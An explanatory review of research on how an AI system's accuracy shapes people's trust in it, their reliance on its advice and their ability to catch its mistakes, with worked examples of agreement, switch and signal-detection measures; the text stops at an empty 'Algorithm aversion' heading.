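# How an AI's accuracy affects people's trust in it and their ability to catch its mistakes

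## What do accuracy, trust, reliance and error detection mean, and how are they measured?

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system often make the final decision. For example, a doctor looks at the system's reading of a scan before making a diagnosis, and a programmer reads the code it wrote before accepting it or sending it back. The quality of the result depends on both how often the AI is right and what the person does with its answers. People who accept every answer also accept all of the AI's mistakes, but they get no benefit from the AI if they ignore it.

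Research on how people rely on automated systems began before present-day AI, with autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that work, describes failures caused by relying on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Computer scientists later studied the same questions with machine-learning advice, and more recently with chatbots and coding agents. The central worry is that people may stop looking for an AI's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

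### The standard experiment

In most experiments on AI advice, a participant judges a case, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The researchers know the correct answers and choose the cases, so they can set how often the AI is right. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used this design with predictions about speed dates. In a shorter version, the participant sees the case and the AI's answer together and responds once, so there is no record of what that participant would have answered without the AI.

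Other experiments give the person only the checking to do. The participant monitors an automated system, or reads its finished work, and has to notice when something is wrong. Two results matter here. The detection rate is the share of the AI's mistakes that the participant catches, while missed errors are the mistakes still there afterwards. They can move in opposite directions. Suppose a reviewer catches 14 of the 20 mistakes in 100 outputs, and then, with a better AI, 2 of the 5 mistakes in another 100. The detection rate has fallen from 70% to 40%, yet missed errors have also fallen, from six to three. Whether that counts as worse checking or a better outcome depends on which number one reads. (Researchers use the term automation complacency for checking a system less than its failure rate warrants.)

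Accuracy, called reliability in the older literature, is the share of cases in which the AI's output is correct. Users rarely know it. They may be told a stated accuracy, usually from a test on earlier data, and they may have some experience of the AI's observed accuracy, its record on the cases they have seen. From these and their own hunches, they form a perceived accuracy, their estimate of how often the AI is right. Yin and colleagues point out that the stated accuracy can mislead because real cases may look quite different from the test data. Users can also be misled by experience, because without feedback on the correct answers they can only check the AI against their own opinion.

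### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which a person follows the AI. Lee and See link the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

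Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, whatever they think of the machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much, and may trust a system greatly mainly because it agrees with them.

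Researchers therefore measure trust and reliance separately. They measure trust by asking participants about it, and reliance by counting what participants do. Yin and colleagues, for example, had participants rate their trust from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). A high rating is not good in itself, because trust should match what the system can do. Lee and See call this match calibration. They distinguish it from resolution, which is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A user whose trust hardly changes when an AI's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% has poor resolution.

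### Counting how often people follow the AI

Yin and colleagues used two measures that later studies have adopted. The agreement fraction is the share of all cases in which the participant's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of cases with differing initial answers in which the participant switched to the AI's answer.

An invented participant, Ruth, judges 100 yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 80 right, and Ruth gets 70 right on her own. Both are right on 60 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right on 20 and Ruth on 10. After seeing the AI's answers, Ruth changes 12 of her own, all in cases where the AI disagreed with her. Ten of these changes are to a right answer and two are to a wrong one.

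Her final answer matches the AI's in 70 + 12 = 82 cases, so her agreement fraction is 82%. Her switch fraction is 12 out of 30, or 40%. The agreement fraction makes her look more willing to follow the AI, but the switch fraction better measures the AI's influence, because she had already chosen the AI's answer in 70 of the 82 cases before seeing its advice. Agreement also tends to rise with the AI's accuracy even if people ignore its advice, because two judges who are usually right will usually agree.

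Neither fraction shows whether Ruth was wise to follow. For that the researcher has to bring in the correct answers, which gives four outcomes:

| | Ruth's final answer follows the AI | Ruth's final answer rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 70: correct reliance | 10: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 12: over-reliance | 8: correct rejection |

Ruth ends with 70 + 8 = 78 right answers, so her joint accuracy with the AI is 78%. That is higher than her own 70% but lower than the AI's 80%. If it were higher than both, researchers would call the result complementarity.

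### Sensitivity and criterion

Ruth might reject good advice because she cannot tell it from bad, or because she dislikes changing her mind. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates these two causes. It assumes that advice varies in how convincing it seems to the person, and that right advice seems more convincing on average than wrong advice, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages. The criterion, written c, is how convincing advice must seem before the person takes it.

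Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply this to disagreements between person and AI. Following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm. The formulas are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 20% becomes −0.84 and 80% becomes +0.84. Ruth took right advice in 10 of 20 disagreements and wrong advice in 2 of 10, so her rates are 50% and 20%. Her d′ is 0.84 and her c is +0.42, where a positive c means a leaning towards rejection.

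Tom sees the same cases as Ruth and gives the same first answers, but he takes right advice 16 times out of 20 and wrong advice 5 times out of 10. His d′ is also 0.84 and his c is −0.42, which means he tells good advice from bad as well as Ruth does but takes more of both. Taking more advice helps him because the AI is right in two-thirds of the cases where it disagrees with him, and he finishes with 81 right answers.

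Real participants look more like Ruth. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were worse than Ruth at telling right advice from wrong and more reluctant to switch. The figures are somewhat rough because four of the datasets lacked the same person's answers before and after the advice, and Berger and colleagues had to infer the switching by comparing separate groups.

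The same arithmetic applies to reviewing an AI's work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the AI's mistakes as the signal to detect, so a hit is a mistake caught and a false alarm is an objection to correct output. The reviewer who caught 14 of 20 mistakes has a hit rate of 70%. If the same reviewer also objected to 8 of the 80 correct outputs, the false-alarm rate is 10% and d′ is about 1.8. The false-alarm rate is essential because someone who objects to everything catches every mistake but has no sensitivity. For this reason, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people use AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and scoring both.

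Error detection is harder to measure when an AI is very accurate, because there are few mistakes to catch. If an AI makes two mistakes and the reviewer catches both, the hit rate is 100% and its z-score is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of mistakes, which gives a hit rate of 2.5 out of 3, or 83%. The z-score is then finite, but two mistakes are still weak evidence of how well the reviewer detects errors.

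Advice can also shift the criterion a person uses to judge the case itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) distinguishes the question "Is this a match?" from "Should I trust this output?" and warns that a recommendation makes these questions harder to keep separate, so an analyst who has just seen the AI's "match" may require a different amount of evidence. Two groups can then score equally well overall but make different kinds of error.

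### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

A weakness of the four-outcome table is that it classifies decisions in hindsight. If the AI is right nine times in ten on some kind of case and Ruth has no other evidence to go on, following it is the sensible choice every time. The table will still count the one case in ten where the AI is wrong as over-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that sorting errors by outcome leads to contradictions. When a person with AI advice does worse than the AI alone, the natural conclusion is that the person followed the advice too little. Yet studies that sort errors by outcome often attribute most of them to people accepting wrong advice. Ruth, for example, would have done better to copy the AI every time, but the table lists 12 cases of over-reliance for her and 10 of under-reliance.

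Their alternative starts from the reliance level: the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. For Ruth that is 40%, the same as her switch fraction. They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Four scores follow from this:

- The baseline is the better of the AI alone and the person alone, here 80.
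- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If that decision-maker could pick the winner of every disagreement it would be 90.
- The constrained benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as Ruth did. Twelve well-chosen switches would give 82.
- Ruth's actual score is 78.

The drop from 90 to 82 comes from following the AI too rarely, and Guo and colleagues call it reliance loss. The drop from 82 to 78 comes from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by the ten-point gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that combining the two judges could add.

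| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI when they disagree | 40% | 70% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Final accuracy | 78% | 81% |
| Reliance loss | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Ruth would gain most from learning that the AI is better than she supposes. That would do little for Tom, who already follows it about as often as he should and needs help in seeing which answers are bad. (Ruth's losses add up to more than 1 because she finished below the baseline.)

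This distinction changes how published experiments should be interpreted. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. In a 2019 experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the study could not have shown much complementarity whatever its participants did.

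The method's benchmark always picks the better answer, so it is an upper bound that no real person could reach, though Guo and colleagues confirmed their conclusions with a less demanding benchmark. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, but someone estimating a house price may well settle on a figure between the two.

### How far studies disagree about the measures

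Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments, most of them from 2023 to 2025, and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take a traditional view, in which appropriate reliance depends only on whether the person's final answer follows right advice and rejects wrong advice. Ten take the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where one of the person's first answer and the AI's advice was right and the other wrong. Two study "dominance", the technology's influence on the person, whether helpful or harmful. The terms conflict, so a person who starts out wrong and adopts the AI's right answer shows "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

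The choice of formula can reverse a finding. Here is Ruth again, on three ways of counting:

| Counted as a share of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All the AI's wrong (or right) answers | 12 of 20: 60% | 10 of 80: 12.5% |
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong (or right) | 2 of 10: 20% | 10 of 20: 50% |
| All disagreements | 2 of 30: 7% | 10 of 30: 33% |

The first row fits the traditional view, the second fits the appropriateness view, and the third uses the formulas that Raees and Papangelis print. Ruth mainly over-relies on the AI in the first row and mainly under-relies on it in the other two. Most of the difference comes from the ten cases in which she and the AI independently made the same mistake, so the AI's advice didn't correct her error but didn't cause it either.

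Measurement varies as much as theory. Of the 22 studies, 16 report final accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance, while 8 use the agreement fraction and 8 the switch fraction. To measure attitudes, 8 use questions about confidence, 5 a trust-in-automation scale and 4 some other trust rating. The wider literature probably varies even more, because the review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Nearly all of these measures classify an answer as right or wrong and the user's response as acceptance or rejection, but a chatbot's reply can be right in some paragraphs and wrong in others, and its user can keep only the correct ones.

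## Do people trust and follow a more accurate AI more?

People mostly do trust and follow a more accurate AI more, though the increase is smaller than the difference in accuracy would justify. They follow an AI somewhat more often after hearing that it is highly accurate, and considerably more often after seeing that it has a good record. Some differences in accuracy have no measurable effect on trust, especially when users can't notice them.

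### Telling people how accurate the AI is

The speed-dating experiments of Yin and colleagues are the most direct test. They recruited American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 1,994 workers each made predictions about 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read a profile of one of the two people, which included that person's ratings of the partner's attractiveness, sincerity and other qualities, and predicted whether that person wanted a second date. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their own.

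One group was told nothing about the model's accuracy. The others were told that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set. All four figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had trained four models with those accuracies that made the same predictions on these 40 dates. Everyone received the same advice, so any differences in how often the groups followed it had to come from the stated accuracy.

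Over the first 20 dates, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variance in the switch fraction, 3.6% in the agreement fraction and 4.9% in participants' ratings of their trust. The effect was real but modest. Participants told that the model was 60% or 70% accurate behaved much like those given no figure, while those told 90% or 95% followed the model more.

People followed the model less often than they should have, even when its stated accuracy was high. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) report in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that participants' final answers matched the model's in about 80% of cases when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%, compared with about 75% when they had no figure. Someone who is usually less accurate than the model and cannot tell which of its answers are wrong would do best to accept nearly all of them.

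Paying people for correct answers had no detectable effect on how often they followed the model or how much they said they trusted it. About half the participants received a flat $1.50, while the rest could also earn ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4 more. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's life-or-death decision, might still matter.

### Seeing the AI's record

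Halfway through the experiment, each participant saw their own accuracy on the first 20 dates and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy had much less effect. It explained 1.4% of the variance in switching and under 1% in agreement and trust ratings, although all three effects remained statistically significant.

Whether people were right to give so much weight to 20 cases depends on how similar the new dates were to those in the earlier test, in which Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 people. If they are similar, a model that got 450 of those 500 right and then 16 out of 20 has been right 89.6% of the time overall, so the 20 cases should barely change people's estimate of its accuracy. The 20 cases may be the better guide if the new dates are different. Participants could not easily judge this, since they knew only that the earlier data set was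 "large".

The second experiment, with 757 new participants, used more extreme records. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the feedback screen reported that the model had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. Before the feedback, participants who had read 90% followed the model more, as in the first experiment. Afterwards, this was still true of those who saw a perfect record, but among those who saw 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference. Those who had read 90% and then saw 55% had good reason to disregard the stated accuracy, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 17,000 attempts.

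The first two experiments could not compare good and bad records directly, because each record came with a different set of dates. In the third, 1,042 participants read that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, then saw it get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. Everyone received the same predictions on the last 20 dates, which made a direct comparison possible. Those who had seen a better record switched to the model's answer more often and reported more trust, whichever figure they had read at the start. The stated accuracy also made a difference this time, even after a record of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect this was because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment, which used 60% and 90%.

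In all three experiments, "observed" accuracy was a number on a screen, and participants never learned which predictions were wrong. People can also learn how accurate a system is by using it. Yin and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Kun Yu and others in which people worked with a simulated factory quality-control system. Nobody told them its accuracy, but they received feedback as they worked. They came to judge its accuracy correctly, and their trust settled at a level that matched it.

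Many AI systems also show users a confidence level for each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and varied the model's confidence, stated accuracy and observed accuracy. Confidence was either low (50% to 80%) or high (80% to 100%), stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and observed accuracy on the first 20 dates was 55% or 95%. As before, everyone received the same yes-or-no predictions for the last 20 dates.

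The table gives the effect of each number on those last 20 dates as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | Higher confidence | Higher stated accuracy | Higher observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions are right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement fraction | no clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
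| Switch fraction | no clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | no clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did. The design explains part of the difference, since the two observed records were 40 percentage points apart and the two stated accuracies only 30. But even per percentage point, observed accuracy affected switching about three times as much as stated accuracy did. A higher stated accuracy increased switching and trust mainly among people who had also seen a good record, which agrees with Yin and colleagues' second experiment.

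People believed predictions with higher confidence scores more, but did not follow them more. One explanation Rechkemmer and Yin suggest is that participants repeated the confidence score when asked to rate, also from 0 to 1, how likely the prediction was to be right. They also suggest that people may switch to the AI's answer only once their belief in it passes some threshold, so a moderate increase in belief often wouldn't be enough to make them switch.

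The effect of stated accuracy was also small in practical terms. Among the groups whose model was actually right 55% of the time, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% made people switch to the model's answer 5.5 percentage points more often before they received any feedback.

### Comparing the AI with oneself

Yin and colleagues also looked at why feedback changed people's behaviour. After feedback, agreement with the model rose in all ten groups of the first experiment, including the four that had read 90% or 95% and then saw 80%. Switching rose too, although in three of these four groups the increase was too small to be statistically clear. If people compare the AI's record with the accuracy they were promised, these four groups should have followed the model less.

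Participants followed the model more after learning that they had scored higher than its stated accuracy, which suggests that they weren't comparing that figure with their own score. This result comes from 176 people who had read that the model's accuracy was 60% or 70%, and whose own score was above that figure but below the model's actual 80%. Their switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group, though two of the groups had only 14 and 16 members.

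The remaining explanation is that people compare their own score with the AI's record. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well as the model, so almost everyone had a reason to follow it more. The exception, in the second experiment, was a group who had read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw it get only 55% right, and had scored even lower themselves. They did not follow the model significantly more. Seeing it fall so far short of its stated accuracy may have offset the effect of seeing it outscore them.

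This analysis was exploratory, and every participant saw the feedback screen. Because there was no group without feedback to compare against, some of the increase could have come from people relying on the model more as a long task went on. Yin and colleagues still draw a practical lesson from the explanation, which is that people should try a task on their own before using an AI for it, so that they know how good they are at it.

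In everyday use, people rarely see their own accuracy next to the AI's. If they overrate themselves, they may not follow the AI even when told clearly how accurate it is. A study by He and colleagues tested whether people ignore accuracy figures because they do not understand them. The 281 participants approved or rejected ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also saw that the AI was 75% accurate. A third group saw the advice, the figure and an analogy comparing the AI's accuracy to the effectiveness of the AstraZeneca vaccine against covid, the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

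Neither the figure nor the analogies changed how often people followed the AI or how much they trusted it. Participants who knew the subject of their analogy well found it more useful and felt they understood the AI better, but they did not rely on the AI differently. The analogies may have done harm, since participants who saw them got 48% of the applications right, against 54% for those who saw only the advice and 55% for those who saw the plain figure. He and colleagues suggest that the analogies reminded people that the AI could be wrong. A follow-up study, in which each of 248 people saw all three kinds of analogy, also found no improvement in reliance.

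The AI was right on seven of the ten applications and participants were right on only about half, so He and colleagues think participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own skill. That is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how skilled participants thought they were. Under-reliance also can't explain all the mistakes, since about half came from accepting bad advice.

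The speed-dating results make the absence of an effect less surprising. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% had no more effect there than stating none, and 75% is not much higher. He and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect an effect about as large as the one Yin and colleagues found across their whole range of accuracies, up to 95%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

### When users cannot tell a good AI from a bad one

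*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) looks at what people assume about an AI when they haven't been told how accurate it is or seen how it has done before. The 545 participants each read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each transcript, then saw an AI's guess for each and could adopt it in place of their own.

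The AI's guesses came from GPT-4, a language model, which had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers selected transcripts so that an inferior adviser was right on one of its five (20%), an average one on two (40%) and a superior one on three (60%). Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Only half the participants learned their adviser's accuracy before making their final choices.

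| Adviser's accuracy | Disclosed? | Transcripts on which people switched | Final accuracy | Change from people's own guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | +0.4 points |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | about +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | about +10 points |

(The switching rates here are shares of all transcripts, not just of disagreements, so they are not comparable with the switch fractions in the speed-dating experiments.)

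Without disclosure, people followed all three advisers about equally often, even though the best was three times as accurate as the worst. This seems to be because they expected each to be equally accurate. When the researchers asked how many of the AI's five guesses were right, the average answer was about three for each adviser. Smaller groups gave much the same answer when they were asked before seeing any of the AI's guesses and could earn $1.50 for a correct estimate.

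Disclosing an adviser's accuracy therefore mattered only when the accuracy was lower than people expected. Disclosure reduced reliance on the inferior and average advisers but hardly affected reliance on the superior one, whose 60% accuracy was what people had already assumed. This may also help explain the loan study. If participants already expected the AI to be right about three-quarters of the time, they learned nothing new from the 75% figure.

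It is less certain that disclosing an adviser's accuracy makes people's final answers more accurate. With the inferior adviser, people who did not know its accuracy ended up significantly less accurate than their own first guesses, while those who knew it stayed about as accurate as before. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the loss. But the two groups' final accuracy was almost the same, 26% and 25%, because the group that learned the adviser's accuracy had started out lower. The evidence is stronger for the average adviser, where final accuracy was 44% among people who knew the adviser's accuracy and 38% among those who did not.

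Comparing the advisers with each other is also complicated because each came with its own five transcripts. People's own guesses were right 28% of the time on the inferior adviser's transcripts, compared with 41% and 37% on the other two sets. The transcripts the AI got wrong seem to have misled people too. The comparison between disclosure and no disclosure is not affected, because both groups read the same transcripts.

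Two other results suggest that people did not make full use of the accuracy figures. Those who knew that their adviser was right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing, still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts. Those who knew they had the superior adviser reached a final accuracy of 46%, but would have reached 60% by copying it every time. Overconfidence may be part of the reason, as He and colleagues suspected in their own study. In the groups with the superior adviser, people estimated, on average, about a 60% chance that their first guesses were right, but only about 37% were.

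### How much performance matters beside other causes of trust

Individual experiments show that accuracy can affect trust, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can compare it with other causes. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covers the older literature on automated systems. In studies that compared groups, features of the automation and features of the person had similar effects on trust (0.53 and 0.49, on a scale much like Cohen's d). In studies that measured correlations, features of the automation were more strongly correlated with trust (0.41) than features of the person (0.16). These categories are broad, so the figures don't isolate the effect of accuracy. In *Trust in AI*, a talk on a meta-analysis of studies about AI, Hancock (2021) said that reliability "remains critical" to trust but described the rigorous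 research as "threadbare".

A newer and larger analysis found performance less important to trust. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined 592 results from 104 articles. The correlation between an AI's performance and trust in it was 0.24, after correction for measurement error. Performance therefore explained about 6% of the variance in trust (the correlation squared), close to what Yin and colleagues found for stated accuracy before feedback. Trust correlated about as strongly with transparency (0.26), and more strongly with human-like qualities (0.32), social influence (0.57) and a favourable attitude to technology in general (0.65).

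The correlation between performance and trust varies widely across settings. Yu estimates that the true correlation lies between −0.09 and 0.56 in 80% of settings, so in some settings better performance probably does not raise trust at all. The correlation was also higher in observational studies (0.36) than in experiments (0.15). A likely reason is that many observational studies ask the same people to rate both the AI's performance and their trust in it, and someone who likes a system will tend to rate it highly on both. The experimental figure is the better guide to how trust would change if an AI's accuracy improved.

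Performance was also more closely related to trust as an attitude (0.28) than as behaviour (0.14), although a formal test did not confirm that how trust was measured mattered. The speed-dating experiments show no such gap. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, stated accuracy affected switching slightly more than it affected trust ratings. In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, observed accuracy affected both about equally.

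Other recent work also treats accuracy as one cause of trust among several. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), another meta-analysis, finds that people trust explainable AI systems more, though the results vary widely between studies. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue that people judge an AI on its morality as well as its performance, and that trust varies with the system, the person and the context. In the loan study, for example, participants who were generally inclined to trust automation switched to the AI's answer more often, whereas the accuracy figure made no detectable difference.

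In Yu's analysis, trust correlated most strongly with perceived ability, at 0.70, compared with 0.24 for performance. Some of that gap arises because the same person rated both trust and perceived ability on a questionnaire, and those ratings overlap. But perceived ability can also differ from actual ability. In the lie-detection experiment, people estimated the same accuracy for three advisers with very different abilities and followed them equally often.

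## How does trust change as an AI gets better, gets worse or makes a mistake?

As people watch an AI work, they revise their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but often not far enough. Their trust follows changes in accuracy even less closely. It usually falls when people notice the AI getting worse, but in several experiments it did not rise again when the AI improved, even though people kept using its advice.

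### How people revise their estimates

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how people's expectations of an AI changed after each answer. In the study, 240 American adults did three tasks with a simulated AI assistant, which was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one. Finally, they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right.

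The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The size of a Bayesian revision depends on how firmly a person holds their starting belief, which one can express as a number of imagined past answers, S₀. Biswas and colleagues worked out S₀ by asking participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. After the AI's answer number t in a task, the formula is

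revision = (outcome − current belief) / (S₀ + t)

where the outcome is 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one.

Suppose Nadia, a hypothetical participant, starts a task believing that the AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen it answer ten questions. If its first answer is wrong, a Bayesian would lower the estimate by 70 / 11, or about 6.4 percentage points. Participants' revisions were on average 52% as large as the Bayesian ones, so Nadia would lower her estimate by about 3.3 points.

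| AI's first answer | Bayesian estimate afterwards | Nadia's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72.7% | 71.4% |
| Wrong | 63.6% | 66.7% |

Even the Bayesian's estimate falls more after a mistake than it rises after a success, because Nadia expected the AI to be right and so learns more from a mistake. Some of the damage that mistakes do to trust is therefore reasonable.

If the AI gets only three of the ten answers right, the Bayesian estimate ends at 50%. Nadia's estimate ends at about 60% if each of her revisions is 52% as large as the Bayesian one. Both are far above the true 30% because ten answers are too few to outweigh a firm starting belief.

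Biswas and colleagues still found slow updating when they changed their rules for excluding inconsistent answers, with estimates between 47% and 52% of the Bayesian rate. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because S₀ comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and errors in it can make people seem less responsive than they are.

Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Those whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since doing well on one task is some evidence that a system is good in general. But carry-over can mislead people about a system with uneven abilities, such as one that is good at questions about pictures and bad at grammar.

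These beliefs predicted whether people let the AI answer the next question. Among participants with the same confidence in themselves, those whose belief was 10 points higher had about 21% higher odds of doing so. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so something else might explain part of this link.

Other research finds that people give a lot of weight to an AI's latest results. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser's reliability often changed without warning. In one experiment, it was right for either 90% or 60% of the first 40 ships and then for 75% of the next 80. The students' estimates of its reliability moved towards the true figure but lagged behind and never fully reached it. The adviser's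 most recent result had a large effect on their estimates.

The model that best fitted these estimates builds on the "delta rule", in which people move their expectation a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. In this model, people learn slowly by default and switch to faster learning when results surprise them, although the students differed a good deal from one another.

The delta rule can explain how people underreact in a short experiment and overreact in a long one. After the first answer, the Bayesian in Nadia's position closes 9% of the gap, so someone who always closes 5% underreacts. By the hundredth answer, the Bayesian closes less than 1%, so the same person overreacts. Overreacting in this sense is a fault only if the AI's accuracy is constant, because recent results deserve extra weight if it may have changed.

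### Expecting near-perfect automation

Researchers often explain strong reactions to mistakes by a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will perform almost flawlessly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that divides this schema into high expectations and all-or-none beliefs that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. Only all-or-none beliefs predicted a loss of trust after errors, so high expectations alone apparently don't make people lose more trust when a machine errs.

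People often underestimate imperfect aids, according to the research reviewed in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, possibly because each error stands out when they expect perfection. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* describes a simulated chemical plant in which participants judged a highly reliable aid to be right only about 75% of the time, significantly below its true reliability. They also trusted a human helper more than an AI, with average ratings of 79 and 67. The researchers suggested calling this an "imperfect automation schema".

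People sometimes overestimate a bad aid. In the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants thought that an adviser with 20% accuracy was right about 60% of the time. People may guess a middling figure for most systems, which is too high for a bad one and too low for a good one. Random errors of judgement will also pull the average estimate of a very good system below its true accuracy, because people can overestimate an aid that is right 95% of the time by at most 5 points but can underestimate it by far more.

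People also start with different expectations. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, initial estimates were about 8 percentage points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation.

### When the mistake comes and how serious it is

People can trust two equally accurate AIs to different degrees. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images each, along with an AI's classifications. Some participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played social media moderators protecting children from harmful images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, labelling something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point, and was either severe or mild, as judged by a separate group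 of 117 people. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a severe mistake on the last image, compared with 3.35 when the mistake was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." This complaint is sensible because an accuracy figure counts all mistakes equally, even though their consequences may be very different.

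Apart from that combination, the effects were modest. Average trust was 3.01 after a mistake at the end and 3.11 after one at the beginning. It was 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. Judging by the test statistic, severity alone explained only about 1% of the variance. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no mistakes, timing and severity each remained barely significant, but the evidence for a combined effect became inconclusive.

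The study also offers only weak evidence that the setting matters. Among the military operators, a severe mistake at the end reduced trust by more than 0.8 points compared with seeing no mistake. Among the moderators, the reduction was 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the comparison group, and was not statistically significant. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Because participants gave their ratings right after the last image, the study doesn't show how long the damage from a late mistake lasts.

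### Algorithm aversion

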